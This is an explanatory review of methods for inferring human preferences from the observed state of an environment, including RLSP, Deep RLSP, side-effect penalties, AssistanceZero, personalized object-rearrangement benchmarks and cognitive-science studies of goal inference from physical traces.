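To find the best weights, RLSP starts with a guess and repeatedly moves θ in the direction that raises ln p(s₀ | θ) fastest. That direction is the gradient. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and the gradient of each p(τ | θ) equals p(τ | θ) times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing p(τ | θ) by p(s₀ | θ) gives the probability that Alice took trajectory τ, given that she ended in s₀. The result is

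∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The second factor is the usual IRL gradient for one trajectory, the observed feature totals minus the totals the model predicts from the same starting point. RLSP averages this difference over every possible past, giving more weight to more probable pasts.

Suppose that, with the current weights, the model predicts an average of 0.2 broken vases at the end of a trip. Every past that ends with an intact vase contains 0 broken vases. The gradient for this feature is 0 − 0.2, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. For a vase that nobody would pass, the prediction is also 0, so the weight does not change.

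The exact gradient also corrects for chance, because Alice chooses an action without knowing exactly what will follow and should get no credit for a lucky outcome. It subtracts the features expected after the state that occurred and adds their average over all the states that could have occurred. With many demonstrations, the luck averages out and an approximation is enough, but Shah and colleagues have only one observed state, so they derive the exact gradient.

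Listing the trajectories one by one is hopeless even in a small grid. With five actions and twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. But many of them pass through the same states, so dynamic programming can do the shared calculations once. For each state s and time t, RLSP stores:

- pₜ(s), the probability that Alice is in s at time t
- Fₜ(s), the total of each feature she can expect to encounter from then on
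- Gₜ(s), the sum of the gradients of all paths that lead to s, each multiplied by the path's probability

It computes F backwards from the last step, then p and G forwards from the first. The rule for G is

Gₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · [pₜ(s) · gₜ(s, a) + Gₜ(s)]

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, π(a | s) is the probability that Alice chooses a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ follows. The term gₜ(s, a) is the contribution of a single step. It measures how far action a raises or lowers the features Alice can expect, compared with her average behaviour in that state. At the end, the whole gradient is G₀(s₀) divided by p₀(s₀). The amount of work grows with the number of steps and possible transitions instead of the number of paths.

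### One estimate or a distribution

RLSP returns a single set of weights. Shah and colleagues give it a bell-shaped prior over the weights, which keeps them from growing too large. Without the prior, increasing the penalty on broken vases might keep improving the explanation for the intact vase. When the prior is centred on zero, a feature gets a weight of zero if the room holds no evidence about it, which amounts to assuming that Alice doesn't care about that feature.

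Shah and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that approximates the whole posterior, which a side-effect penalty needs. It starts with random weights, repeatedly proposes a small random change, and computes how likely the observed state is under the new weights. It always accepts a change that increases the product of likelihood and prior, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. The weights it visits form a sample from the posterior.

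This version was slower and noisier than RLSP in initial experiments, so they did not develop it further. In those experiments, they used only the mean of the sample. They suggest that later work could use the full distribution to make a robot cautious about risks, or to find features it is unsure about and ask Alice. This version is therefore more relevant than RLSP for a penalty on harm to bystanders.

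### Adding Alice's reward to the task

The robot cannot simply maximise the inferred reward, because it would then mostly stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the observed state, so the reward it infers usually rates that state as close to the best possible. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour cleaning it, even when she has asked for it to be cleaned.

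Shah and colleagues therefore add the two rewards:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_spec contains the weights that Alice specified for the task, and λ sets their importance. It works in the opposite direction to the caring coefficient α₂ in the Toronto formula, because a higher λ makes the robot care more about its task.

They also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior, so that RLSP would return a combined reward directly. This looks more principled than adding the specified and inferred rewards, but it assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles the one she gave the robot. She probably gave the robot that reward to make it change something, so the two will differ in predictable ways. The two methods performed very similarly, with addition slightly more robust.

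Neither method determines how large λ should be. The experimenters tuned it for RLSP and for the competing methods, so the results show what each method can do with a well-chosen weight. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would find the choice harder. Lindner, Shah and colleagues later reran these environments in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) and found no clear way to balance the inferred reward against the specified one. They increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which made sense only because they knew the specified reward led to bad behaviour.

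With the sum, the robot counts a broken vase as bad in itself, whereas the Toronto formula measures what Alice could still achieve afterwards. To use RLSP in the Toronto formula, a designer would have to compute a value function for each plausible θ, and would again need the distribution that the faster algorithm does not provide.

### The environments

Shah and colleagues built a set of gridworlds in which the specified reward usually leaves out something that matters. Each gridworld also has a true reward, which the robot never sees and the experimenters use to score its behavior. They compared RLSP with three baselines. The first follows the specified reward alone, and the second adds a penalty for any change in the features of the observed state. The third adds a penalty called relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018. It lowers the robot's reward when its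 actions make states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
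| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

These results are for a robot that knows where Alice started. In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight and the robot walked around the vase. Both penalties worked too, so this environment does not show that inferring preferences is necessary. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight, only because most routes to Alice's door cross one.

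The toy train environment tests whether a method can distinguish what people do from what happens anyway. The train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalised for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, which Alice did not control, but it penalised breaking the train.

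In the apple environment, Alice has picked two apples from three trees and put them in a basket. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot must infer its task. RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight and apples on the trees a negative one, and the robot went on harvesting. RLSP also gave a small positive weight to carrying apples, which is only a means of getting them to the basket. The two penalties gave the robot no reason to pick anything.

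The battery environment contains a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and used batteries are not replaced. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived, and the train was still running. The specified reward covers both the running train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage, so neither penalized robot kept the train going in the hard version. The RLSP robot picked up the battery, waited at the door, and left the door only to deliver the battery to the train.

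But it did so partly for the wrong reason. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences would have left almost the same evidence. This did no harm here because batteries were only useful for powering the train. If people also needed batteries for a torch, the same inferred reward could encourage the robot to get rid of them.

### The vase that Alice never passed

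In the last environment, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it is on the robot's route. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase, but it left the vase intact under either penalty.

This inference was correct, because Alice had no real opportunity to break the vase, so its survival was almost no evidence of her wishes. Lindner and colleagues describe the environment as a demonstration of what an algorithm should not be able to learn. The problem arises when the agent treats a lack of evidence that people care about something as evidence that they don't. Relative reachability protects the vase because breaking it is irreversible, whether or not there is evidence that anyone wants it. An agent that relies on traces of people's actions will be least careful with the things they have had the least reason to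 go near, some of which may be precious.

Robots usually won't know where a person started, so Shah and colleagues repeated the experiments with a uniform distribution over Alice's possible starting states. Unexpectedly, this fixed the failure in the far-away vase room. Some of Alice's possible pasts now began at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to her goal would have broken the vase. The intact vase was therefore evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked around it.

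The invented numbers from earlier illustrate this result. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that Alice's ten trips took her past the vase. If she is indifferent, the vase survives with probability 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.55. If she is careful, it survives with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio in favor of her being careful is therefore 1.7, wherever the vase stands. Uncertainty about her route raises the ratio from 1 to 1.7 for a vase she never passed, and lowers it from 8.4 to 1.7 for one she passed on every trip.

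The experiments followed the same pattern. In the original vase room, the negative weight on broken vases shrank, but the robot still avoided the vase. The unjustified positive weight on carpets disappeared because RLSP now considered many routes that avoided carpets. The weight on apples in the basket fell because Alice might have started with one or two there, but the robot still harvested apples. It also still delivered the battery in both versions of that environment.

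The robot avoids the far vase because it considers journeys that Alice did not make. The result was good because Alice did care about the vase, but the robot would have taken the same detour if she hadn't. Still, a detour usually takes little extra time and a broken vase is permanent, so an agent that doesn't know how people have moved may do better to stay uncertain than to assume one particular past.

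### The wrong amount of time

RLSP also requires a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues ran it with wrong values of T and measured how much of the true reward the robot obtained.

Performance fell when the assumed time was too short, because one or two actions could serve many different goals and so revealed little about Alice's. When the assumed time was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But it became worse at learning what to do. If Alice had collected only two apples in what the robot believed were 100 steps, it concluded that she didn't want apples very much. The battery environment was even harder to explain, since the only possibility was that she had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in.

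In these cases performance fell gradually towards what the specified reward alone would have achieved. Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong T does not make the robot perform worse than it would without RLSP, but they add that this may hold only in their gridworlds. People make long plans in real life, and a robot that considers only the last part of a plan may infer a bad reward.

Overestimating the time is also more harmful than the vase result suggests. In the invented example, two trips favour care by only 1.5 to 1, but a robot that believes there were ten will calculate odds of 8.4 to 1. This overconfidence makes the robot safer when it is deciding whether to break something, but would mislead it if it had to choose which of two things to protect and one had been in the room for much less time than it assumed.

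### Known dynamics and good features

The robot can learn so much from a single state only because it already knows a great deal. Knowing the environment's dynamics lets it separate what Alice did from what would have happened without her. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of dust, which settles on a vase under almost any reward function. A robot that knows this has no reason to think Alice values a dusty vase. But a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones and doesn't know that dust settles by itself will conclude that she wants the dust there.

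Without a model of the environment's dynamics, a robot could only look for patterns in the current state and preserve them. It might protect vases because most vases are intact, but it might also stop people from putting up warning signs at cliffs because most cliffs have none. The robot cannot learn the dynamics from a single state, so outside a gridworld it would have to learn them while acting and revise its beliefs about the past as it learned.

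The choice of features matters just as much. If the reward could be any function of the state, one perfect explanation would be that Alice wants exactly the observed state and nothing else. Lindner and colleagues call such a reward degenerate, and the robot could not learn from it which changes matter. In the gridworlds, the experimenters gave the robot part of the answer by supplying features such as "number of broken vases". As with the list of goals in the workshop, the robot does not protect anything missing from the list of features.

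### States that mislead

RLSP treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan. It inherits this assumption from maximum causal entropy IRL, where demonstrations do end, but Alice will keep acting after the robot arrives. If the robot arrives the day before she moves out, it may infer that she likes rooms full of cardboard boxes. Similarly, the half-finished drawer in the workshop could lead it to infer that she wanted to leave the drawer unfinished.

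A state can also reflect what people didn't have time to do. Lindner and colleagues imagine that Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess reveals little about how clean he wants it.

Some preferences leave no trace because no human action satisfied them. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would miss this preference because the atmosphere meets it in spite of what people do. RLSP might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since human activity has been adding it. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots that may become important for more capable systems. The far-away vase is a smaller example of the same problem, since people care about it but have not had to act to protect it.

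RLSP also assumes that one person with fixed preferences produced the whole state. In real environments, many people shape the state, they get in each other's way, and their preferences change. If cabinet-makers use the workshop every day and a sculptor comes once a month, the cabinet-makers will leave nearly all the traces. The state also reflects what people wanted when they last touched things, which may have been years ago.

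Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest using the differences between people to split each person's reward into a task, such as reaching the black door, and a "frame" of things to leave unchanged, such as intact vases. People have different tasks but share much of the frame, so a model of several people could give each their own task and a shared frame. The robot would then add only the frame to its specified reward. This version would be the most useful for bystanders, because the frame would apply even to people the robot has never encountered. It would also make the robot less likely to perform a task it has inferred, such as picking apples, instead of the one Alice set.

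### Wanted effects and value-neutral penalties

Relative reachability needs much less than RLSP. It requires the dynamics but no features, model of human choice or history of the room. Shah's main argument for inferring preferences anyway is that a value-neutral penalty, one that doesn't depend on what people want, also discourages effects they want.

The hard battery environment is the clearest experimental case. Shah and Krasheninnikov add an everyday example in which a robot told to get coffee might buy it rather than make it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. Almost every useful action is irreversible in some way, as are many actions that nobody minds. Shah doubts that adjusting the penalty's strength can solve this. A weak penalty will allow some harm, a strong one will stop the robot from being useful, and an intermediate one may do some of both.

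Krakovna largely accepts the point about values. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she said that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which the observer needs to know something about human preferences to judge the effect.

However, there is a good argument for a neutral penalty, one that ignores preferences. It may still work when the robot has misunderstood what people want, whereas a penalty based on that misunderstanding will fail in the same places. The far-away vase is an example, and it suggests that a designer might keep some neutral protection against irreversible changes that the traces give no information about.

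The gridworld results cannot settle this disagreement. Shah and colleagues designed the environments to show the strengths and limits of their own method. They did not run RLSP on the environments that Krakovna and colleagues had built for relative reachability. In those environments, no person has acted before the robot arrives, so RLSP's central assumption is false. They also used the original form of the relative reachability penalty as their baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a revised version that compares the results of each action with those of doing nothing at that step, which avoids some unwanted incentives in environments that change by themselves. The revised version would probably still fail the hard battery test, because using the last battery makes every state with a battery remaining unreachable.

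Shah presents RLSP as a way to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without asking them for more feedback. It does not aim to prevent catastrophes, as many people hope impact penalties will, so he does not offer it as a replacement for them. He also warns against treating the inferred reward as a complete statement of human values for a powerful system to maximise. Without a good model of Alice's mistakes, the robot cannot learn to do better than she did, so it should mostly leave things as they are.

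In keeping with this caution, his dissertation shows how the observed state can supply a prior over Alice's reward function, which the robot then updates as it interacts with her. An agent that accounts for bystanders' preferences could likewise start with a distribution based on the state of the room and revise it when people arrive.

### After 2019

Later work removed some practical obstacles. Lindner and colleagues developed Deep RLSP, which samples likely pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state, learns its own features, and depends much less on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. Research on how people interpret the traces others leave has also produced faster ways to infer goals from a single snapshot.

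Lindner and colleagues first checked Deep RLSP on the 2019 gridworlds. They used the original features because the algorithm could not have learned them there. For example, the doors in the vase room are just locations, and nothing marks them as important. The robot behaved as it had with RLSP and again learned nothing significant about the far-away vase.

They also tried a shortcut that ignores the past and rewards the robot for keeping the features close to those of the observed state. With this shortcut, the robot broke the vase because the intact room had a value of zero for "number of broken vases", which gave that feature no weight. Counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed this. In the battery environment, the shortcut inferred that batteries should not be used up, because it ignored how the train came to be running. Simulating the past solved both problems. However,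 Deep RLSP still assumes that a single person produced the state, and Lindner and colleagues expect that settings with many people will require new algorithms.

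## Larger experiments: simulated robots, human-made buildings and household rooms

RLSP needs a list of every possible state, which is impossible to make outside a small grid because a robot's joints alone can take infinitely many positions. Deep RLSP, from Lindner and Shah, replaces the list with neural networks. Other groups have instead learned from things people made, such as houses in Minecraft and arrangements of kitchen shelves.

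### Simulating backwards

RLSP averages over every past that could have led to the observed state. Deep RLSP samples some of these pasts by starting at the observed state and working backwards with two networks. The inverse policy estimates which action the person took just before reaching a given state. The inverse dynamics model then estimates which state that action started from. Repeating the two steps produces a plausible past.

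The algorithm then starts from the earliest state of that past and simulates forwards, using a person who acts on the current estimate of the reward. It changes the weights θ in proportion to

(average feature totals of the backward simulations) − (average feature totals of the forward simulations)

As in RLSP, this lowers the weight on broken vases when the observed vase is intact but it breaks in the forward simulations. The updates stop when the two sets of simulations match.

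The features come from a third network, a variational autoencoder, which represents each state as 30 numbers and learns to reconstruct the state from them. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Because this network trains mostly on the results of random actions, its features capture what varies in the environment, whether or not people care about it. In a cluttered room, the network might devote little of its capacity to a small vase.

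Deep RLSP also does not use any knowledge of where the person began, because its inverse networks train on runs from many starting points. This makes the assumed length of the past matter less than in RLSP, but it loses some evidence. For example, if Alice is leaving San Francisco airport, the algorithm cannot use the fact that she started in New York rather than Tokyo to work out which flight she took.

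### Running, hopping and balancing

Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pendulum, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained a controller on the true reward for each task and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from those states, trained a new controller on the inferred reward, and scored that controller on the true reward.

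The main baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a controller until a second network can't reliably distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. For each state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL also received the action and the next state. Lindner and Shah also tested the shortcut that had failed in the gridworlds. It ignores the past and rewards states whose features are similar to those of the observed states.

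| Task | Original controller | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Shortcut, 1 state | GAIL, 1 transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 47 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, penalty for a fall | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 990 |

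Each score is an average over three runs, and in some cases the runs vary widely. The pendulum's 303 has a standard error of 299, which suggests that one run succeeded and the other two failed. The first hopper result is also misleading, because GAIL scored well by standing still or falling slowly, while the Deep RLSP hopper jumped and then fell over.

The shortcut beat the full algorithm at running, probably because one snapshot, which includes joint speeds, almost specifies the task. Simulating the past helped more with less obvious skills. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, while the shortcut produced nothing similar. Leaping was harder and took 50 states to match well. Lindner and Shah judged these skills by watching videos because their numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive.

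No person produced any of these states. For the running, hopping and pendulum tasks, the original controllers were trained with the same algorithm that Deep RLSP uses to model human choice, so the tests hardly exposed it to the errors that arise when people choose differently from the model. The MuJoCo tests did not measure side effects, and Deep RLSP returned a single reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions.

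The inferred rewards could also guide only a little training. When Lindner and Shah trained controllers for longer on the rewards inferred for balancing and leaping, the behaviour got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or flip forwards. This is a problem for a penalty that values each state by how well a bystander could pursue an inferred goal from there, because it would need a reward that still produces the intended behaviour when optimised thoroughly.

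Deep RLSP also looked back only ten steps. Errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulated over longer pasts, and the results were worse with up to 30 steps. Ten steps are enough to reconstruct a jump, but the state of a workshop may reflect months of activity.

### Houses that people built

In an assistance game, an assistant and a user share a reward function that only the user knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in a simplified version of Minecraft. The user wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block scores 1 point, and each incorrect change scores −1.

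The distribution over houses came from CraftAssist, an earlier dataset for which Gray and colleagues had asked study participants to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses that were up to twice the permitted size, and set some houses aside for testing. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

There are too many possible goals for the assistant to list, so its network estimates the probability of each of ten block types at every position in the finished house, and revises these estimates as the user builds. A uniform distribution over all possible arrangements of blocks would be useless here because it treats every position as independent, so the assistant could infer nothing about one wall from seeing the opposite one finished. The network learned from human-made houses how the parts of a house fit together.

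This comes much closer to a learned goal distribution than the single reward estimates of Deep RLSP or of Senadeera and colleagues' agents. But separate probabilities for each position leave out how the blocks in a house are related. If half of the houses are entirely stone and half entirely wood, each position gets a probability of 0.5 for each material, and the network's output does not show that a mixed house is unlikely. A reward that simply counts correct blocks does not need this information, but a harm-only or worst-case penalty would, because it has to evaluate each whole goal separately.

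AssistanceZero plans by simulating many possible continuations, using its predictions of the goal and the user's next actions. With a simulated user, it built 27% of the house and reduced the user's building actions from 200 to 158. A carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't plan ahead, built 7%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to decide how the simulated user should behave. They compared eight models with recordings of five people, and the two that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions worst. One of these, which approximated Boltzmann rationality, completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Its prediction error was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for the best model that imitated the recordings. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which had an error of 2.0 and completed 26% in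 the same time. IRL often relies on Boltzmann-rational models to interpret behaviour, so this result is a practical reason to worry about the goals it infers, although five people are a small sample.

Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed other incorrect ones.

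Participants followed a displayed plan from the same collection as the training houses. The study therefore shows that the assistant can help with houses it has never seen, but not that its distribution matches what new people want. CraftAssist contributors had all been asked to build a house, so the training data gave no indication that someone might want a bridge or an empty plot.

### Where people put things

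Household arrangements are closer to the evidence that a bystander leaves behind. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark of 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object, made by 72 online workers. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one simulated piece of furniture, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet.

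For each test, the researchers took one arrangement and removed some or all of its objects. A system had to put them back, using the same person's other five arrangements, the objects still in place, or both. The main measure was the share of removed objects that it returned to the surface the person had chosen. These are the results for types of furniture that did not appear in training:

| System | Evidence about the person | Uses GPT-4? | Correct placements |
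|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | past arrangements and current one | yes | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without asking questions | past arrangements and current one | yes | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | one past arrangement | yes | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | current arrangement only | no | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | past arrangements only | no | 0.28 |

The existing arrangement seems to help, but the table cannot show how much because the systems also differed in other ways. TidyBot-Random was given one past arrangement while the two leading systems were given five, and ConSOR, the only system that relied entirely on the current arrangement, did not use GPT-4. Running the same system with and without the objects already in place would be a cleaner test. The best evidence that these objects help is that ConSOR made about as many errors as TidyBot-Random once at least eight were in place, despite having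 no past arrangements and no large language model.

Part of the difficulty was that people's habits were flexible. A single worker's fridge arrangements varied more than those generated from fixed rules. When most surfaces were empty, the systems were better at working out which objects belonged together than which shelf they belonged on. A robot that treats one observed arrangement as the only acceptable one would therefore preserve details that its owner does not care about.

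### Objects that should stay where they are

PARSEC assumes that every removed object belongs somewhere on the furniture. Collin and Ayub (2026) drop this assumption in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*. Their system, APOLLO, can abstain, leaving an object unplaced because it does not belong in the person's arrangement.

APOLLO trains a small model for each person and environment, using five past arrangements. It repeatedly removes objects from these arrangements, and the model learns to put them back, given what remains. For a new object, the model assigns a probability to each surface and to leaving the object unplaced. If the two most likely options are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the decision to a large language model.

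On PARSEC, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM, and used the language model for only 23% of objects. The small model alone also scored 59%. Five arrangements by one person were therefore enough for it to match ContextSortLM, which relied on GPT-4's general knowledge.

PARSEC cannot test abstention, so Collin and Ayub created a second benchmark, APOR. A language model, rather than people, produced its 900 arrangements of whole rooms by role-playing ten organising styles, such as keeping everything within easy reach or filling every surface. Collin and Ayub then randomly discarded 60% of the objects that the model had left unplaced, so the benchmark's overall abstention rate of 17% partly reflects that choice.

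| System on APOR | All objects | Objects that belong somewhere | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

APOLLO combined some of the strengths of both methods, but on average it put away more than half of the objects it should have left alone. It leaves an object unplaced when it predicts that the person would. When it is uncertain, it consults the language model and acts on the answer. An agent designed to avoid harming bystanders would also need to be able to leave an object alone when it is uncertain what they want.

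APOR measures more directly how much existing objects help. When the number of objects already correctly placed rose from five to ten, APOLLO's accuracy increased from 0.327 to 0.359 and the small model's from 0.296 to 0.370, while ContextSortLM's fell slightly, from 0.251 to 0.243. Some of the small model's improvement may come from a change in the mix of remaining objects. When more objects are already in place, a larger share of the rest should be left unplaced, and the small model is good at recognising those.

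Misplaced objects had little effect. With two of ten objects in the wrong place, APOLLO's accuracy fell by 0.005 and ContextSortLM's by 0.014. This is encouraging for agents that learn from untidy rooms, but the errors were random, and people's mess often follows a pattern.

### What the owner would lose

An agent can infer little from an object's location about how much its owner would lose if the agent moved it or threw it out. In the workshop, suppose a system is 95% sure that the hammer belongs on its rack, where misplacing it would mean a loss of 1 unit, but gives only a 10% chance that anyone wants the scrap wood, which would be worth 200 units to a sculptor. The expected loss is 0.95 units from misplacing the hammer and 20 from throwing out the wood, so an agent that gave priority to the object it could place most confidently would protect the hammer over the wood, even though the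 wood has the larger expected loss.

None of these systems learns both the probabilities and the losses. AssistanceZero has a rich distribution over houses, but its designers gave every block the same value. APOLLO has probabilities for where things go, but no measure of how bad each mistake would be. Deep RLSP infers how much different features matter, but it gives only one estimate and has no human data.

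People can also put an object in the same place for different reasons. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange simulated kitchens and living rooms, and measured whether they placed items to fit the space, to be easy to reach, to sit near related items, or to be where others would expect them. A photograph of a mug by the kettle wouldn't show why it was put there, but the reason affects how much moving it would matter. Moving it to a high shelf would be a daily nuisance for someone who keeps it by the kettle because they use it every morning, while someone who put it there only because mugs usually go there may hardly notice.

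*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) directly measured people's reactions to changes. In the study, 199 people set simulated dinner tables, rated each one, and then rated a version in which the computer had shifted and rotated the objects. For the smallest shifts, 73% rated the altered table within 20 points of their own on a 100-point scale. When shifts could be up to ten times as large, only 20% did.

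Ramachandruni and Chernova's results suggest that outsiders may be more tolerant. They asked 108 people to judge how well each system had matched somebody else's preferences. These raters accepted most variations and objected mainly when irrelevant objects took up easily reached or special-purpose places, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an agent that asks third parties how much a bystander would mind could underestimate the harm. Neither study asked about destroyed or discarded objects, which could involve much larger losses.

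Newman and colleagues also show that general knowledge may reveal little about individual taste. Participants chose from 25 objects of each type, such as 25 different forks. Without examples of a person's earlier tables, a 2024 vision-language model picked the exact object 3.7% of the time, about the same as choosing randomly within the right type. Two examples raised this to 9%, but four did not improve it further. Newer models may do better, but an agent has no such examples for a bystander it has never encountered.

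The simplest remedy is to ask the user. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *EgoAsk* that a robot can recognise a cup but cannot reliably tell from its appearance whose it is or what they use it for. Their system watches through the user's smart glasses and asks about an object while the person is handling it. In a study with 18 people, 11 preferred this to being asked after the task or deciding for themselves what to teach. However, this method requires the owner to be present.

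People's changes to a room can also indicate what they want. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps a robot's planned motion fixed while a person moves objects around it. Because only the objects have moved, the robot can attribute the changes to preferences about them, including preferences that people cannot express by correcting the robot's movements. Similarly, an agent could watch which of its own changes bystanders reverse and how much effort they spend doing so. This would be more direct evidence of loss than a tidy shelf, but it comes only after the agent has acted, and bystanders cannot reverse some changes, such as a broken vase.

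## Experiments with people: how humans infer goals from traces

Someone who finds an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil and a half-finished crossword can guess a lot about the receptionist. Cognitive scientists have studied this ability with models closely related to RLSP. They have run experiments to test whether people draw the conclusions these models predict, and one group has found a much faster way to compute those conclusions.

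### Crumbs on the floor

In Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger's *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), participants saw plans of rooms measuring seven squares by seven. Each room had three possible goals in its corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way through. Participants judged which door that person had used and which corner that person was heading for.

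The researchers propose that people do this by event reconstruction, which means working out what the absent person probably did and using those actions to infer the goal. Their model gives each combination of door d and goal g a probability, given the scene s:

P(d, g | s) ∝ P(d, g) · Σ P(s | t) · P(t | d, g)

The sum runs over all paths t. P(t | d, g) comes from a nearly error-free Boltzmann choice model, so the shortest routes get almost all the probability. P(s | t) is zero if the path misses the crumbs. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the path's length, because the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the path.

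Suppose the crumbs are on the workshop floor. Every shortest route to the key hook is 5 squares long and crosses the crumbs. The shortest routes to the scrap heap are 10 squares long, and only half cross the crumbs. The likelihood of crumbs at that spot is 1/5 = 0.2 if the visitor wanted the hook and 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 if the visitor wanted the heap. With even prior odds, the probability that the visitor wanted the hook is 0.8. If only one visitor in ten goes to the hook, that probability falls to 0.31.

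| Task | Participants | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Infer goal and door from one pile of crumbs | 40 | 0.94 |
| The same, knowing the person's nine earlier visits | 160 | 0.91 |
| Decide whether one person or two left two piles | 40 | 0.76 |

Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that people just choose the corner nearest the crumbs, with a statistical model that used only distances and the number of doors. Its correlation with the goal judgements was 0.49, even though they had fitted it to participants' answers.

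The second task is the most relevant to inferring a distribution over goals. Participants saw how often the person had used each door or gone to each goal, and they combined this record with the new crumbs much as Bayes' rule requires. An agent that knows a workshop's regular visitors would likewise have to combine what it knows of their past behavior with the new traces it finds.

The third task is relevant to RLSP's assumption that a single person produced the whole state. People could often tell when one path was not enough to explain the scene. But the task used only 15 scenes, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.91.

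In a separate experiment, 40 people each drew one path they thought the person had taken in each room. The share of drawn paths that ended at each goal, or began at each door, correlated at 0.89 with the probabilities the first group had given. The share of people who guess an answer therefore seems roughly proportional to how plausible that answer is. This supports crowdsourcing the distribution, which Alamdari and colleagues suggested but did not develop. A designer could ask many people for one guess each, without asking anyone to estimate probabilities.

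### Children and missing traces

Young children can make similar inferences. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger found that four- to six-year-olds could match a static scene to the state of mind of the person who had left it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in their review of this research, describe children looking at pictures of a dresser with some drawers left open. The children judged whether somebody had been searching or just playing, and how well the person knew where to look.

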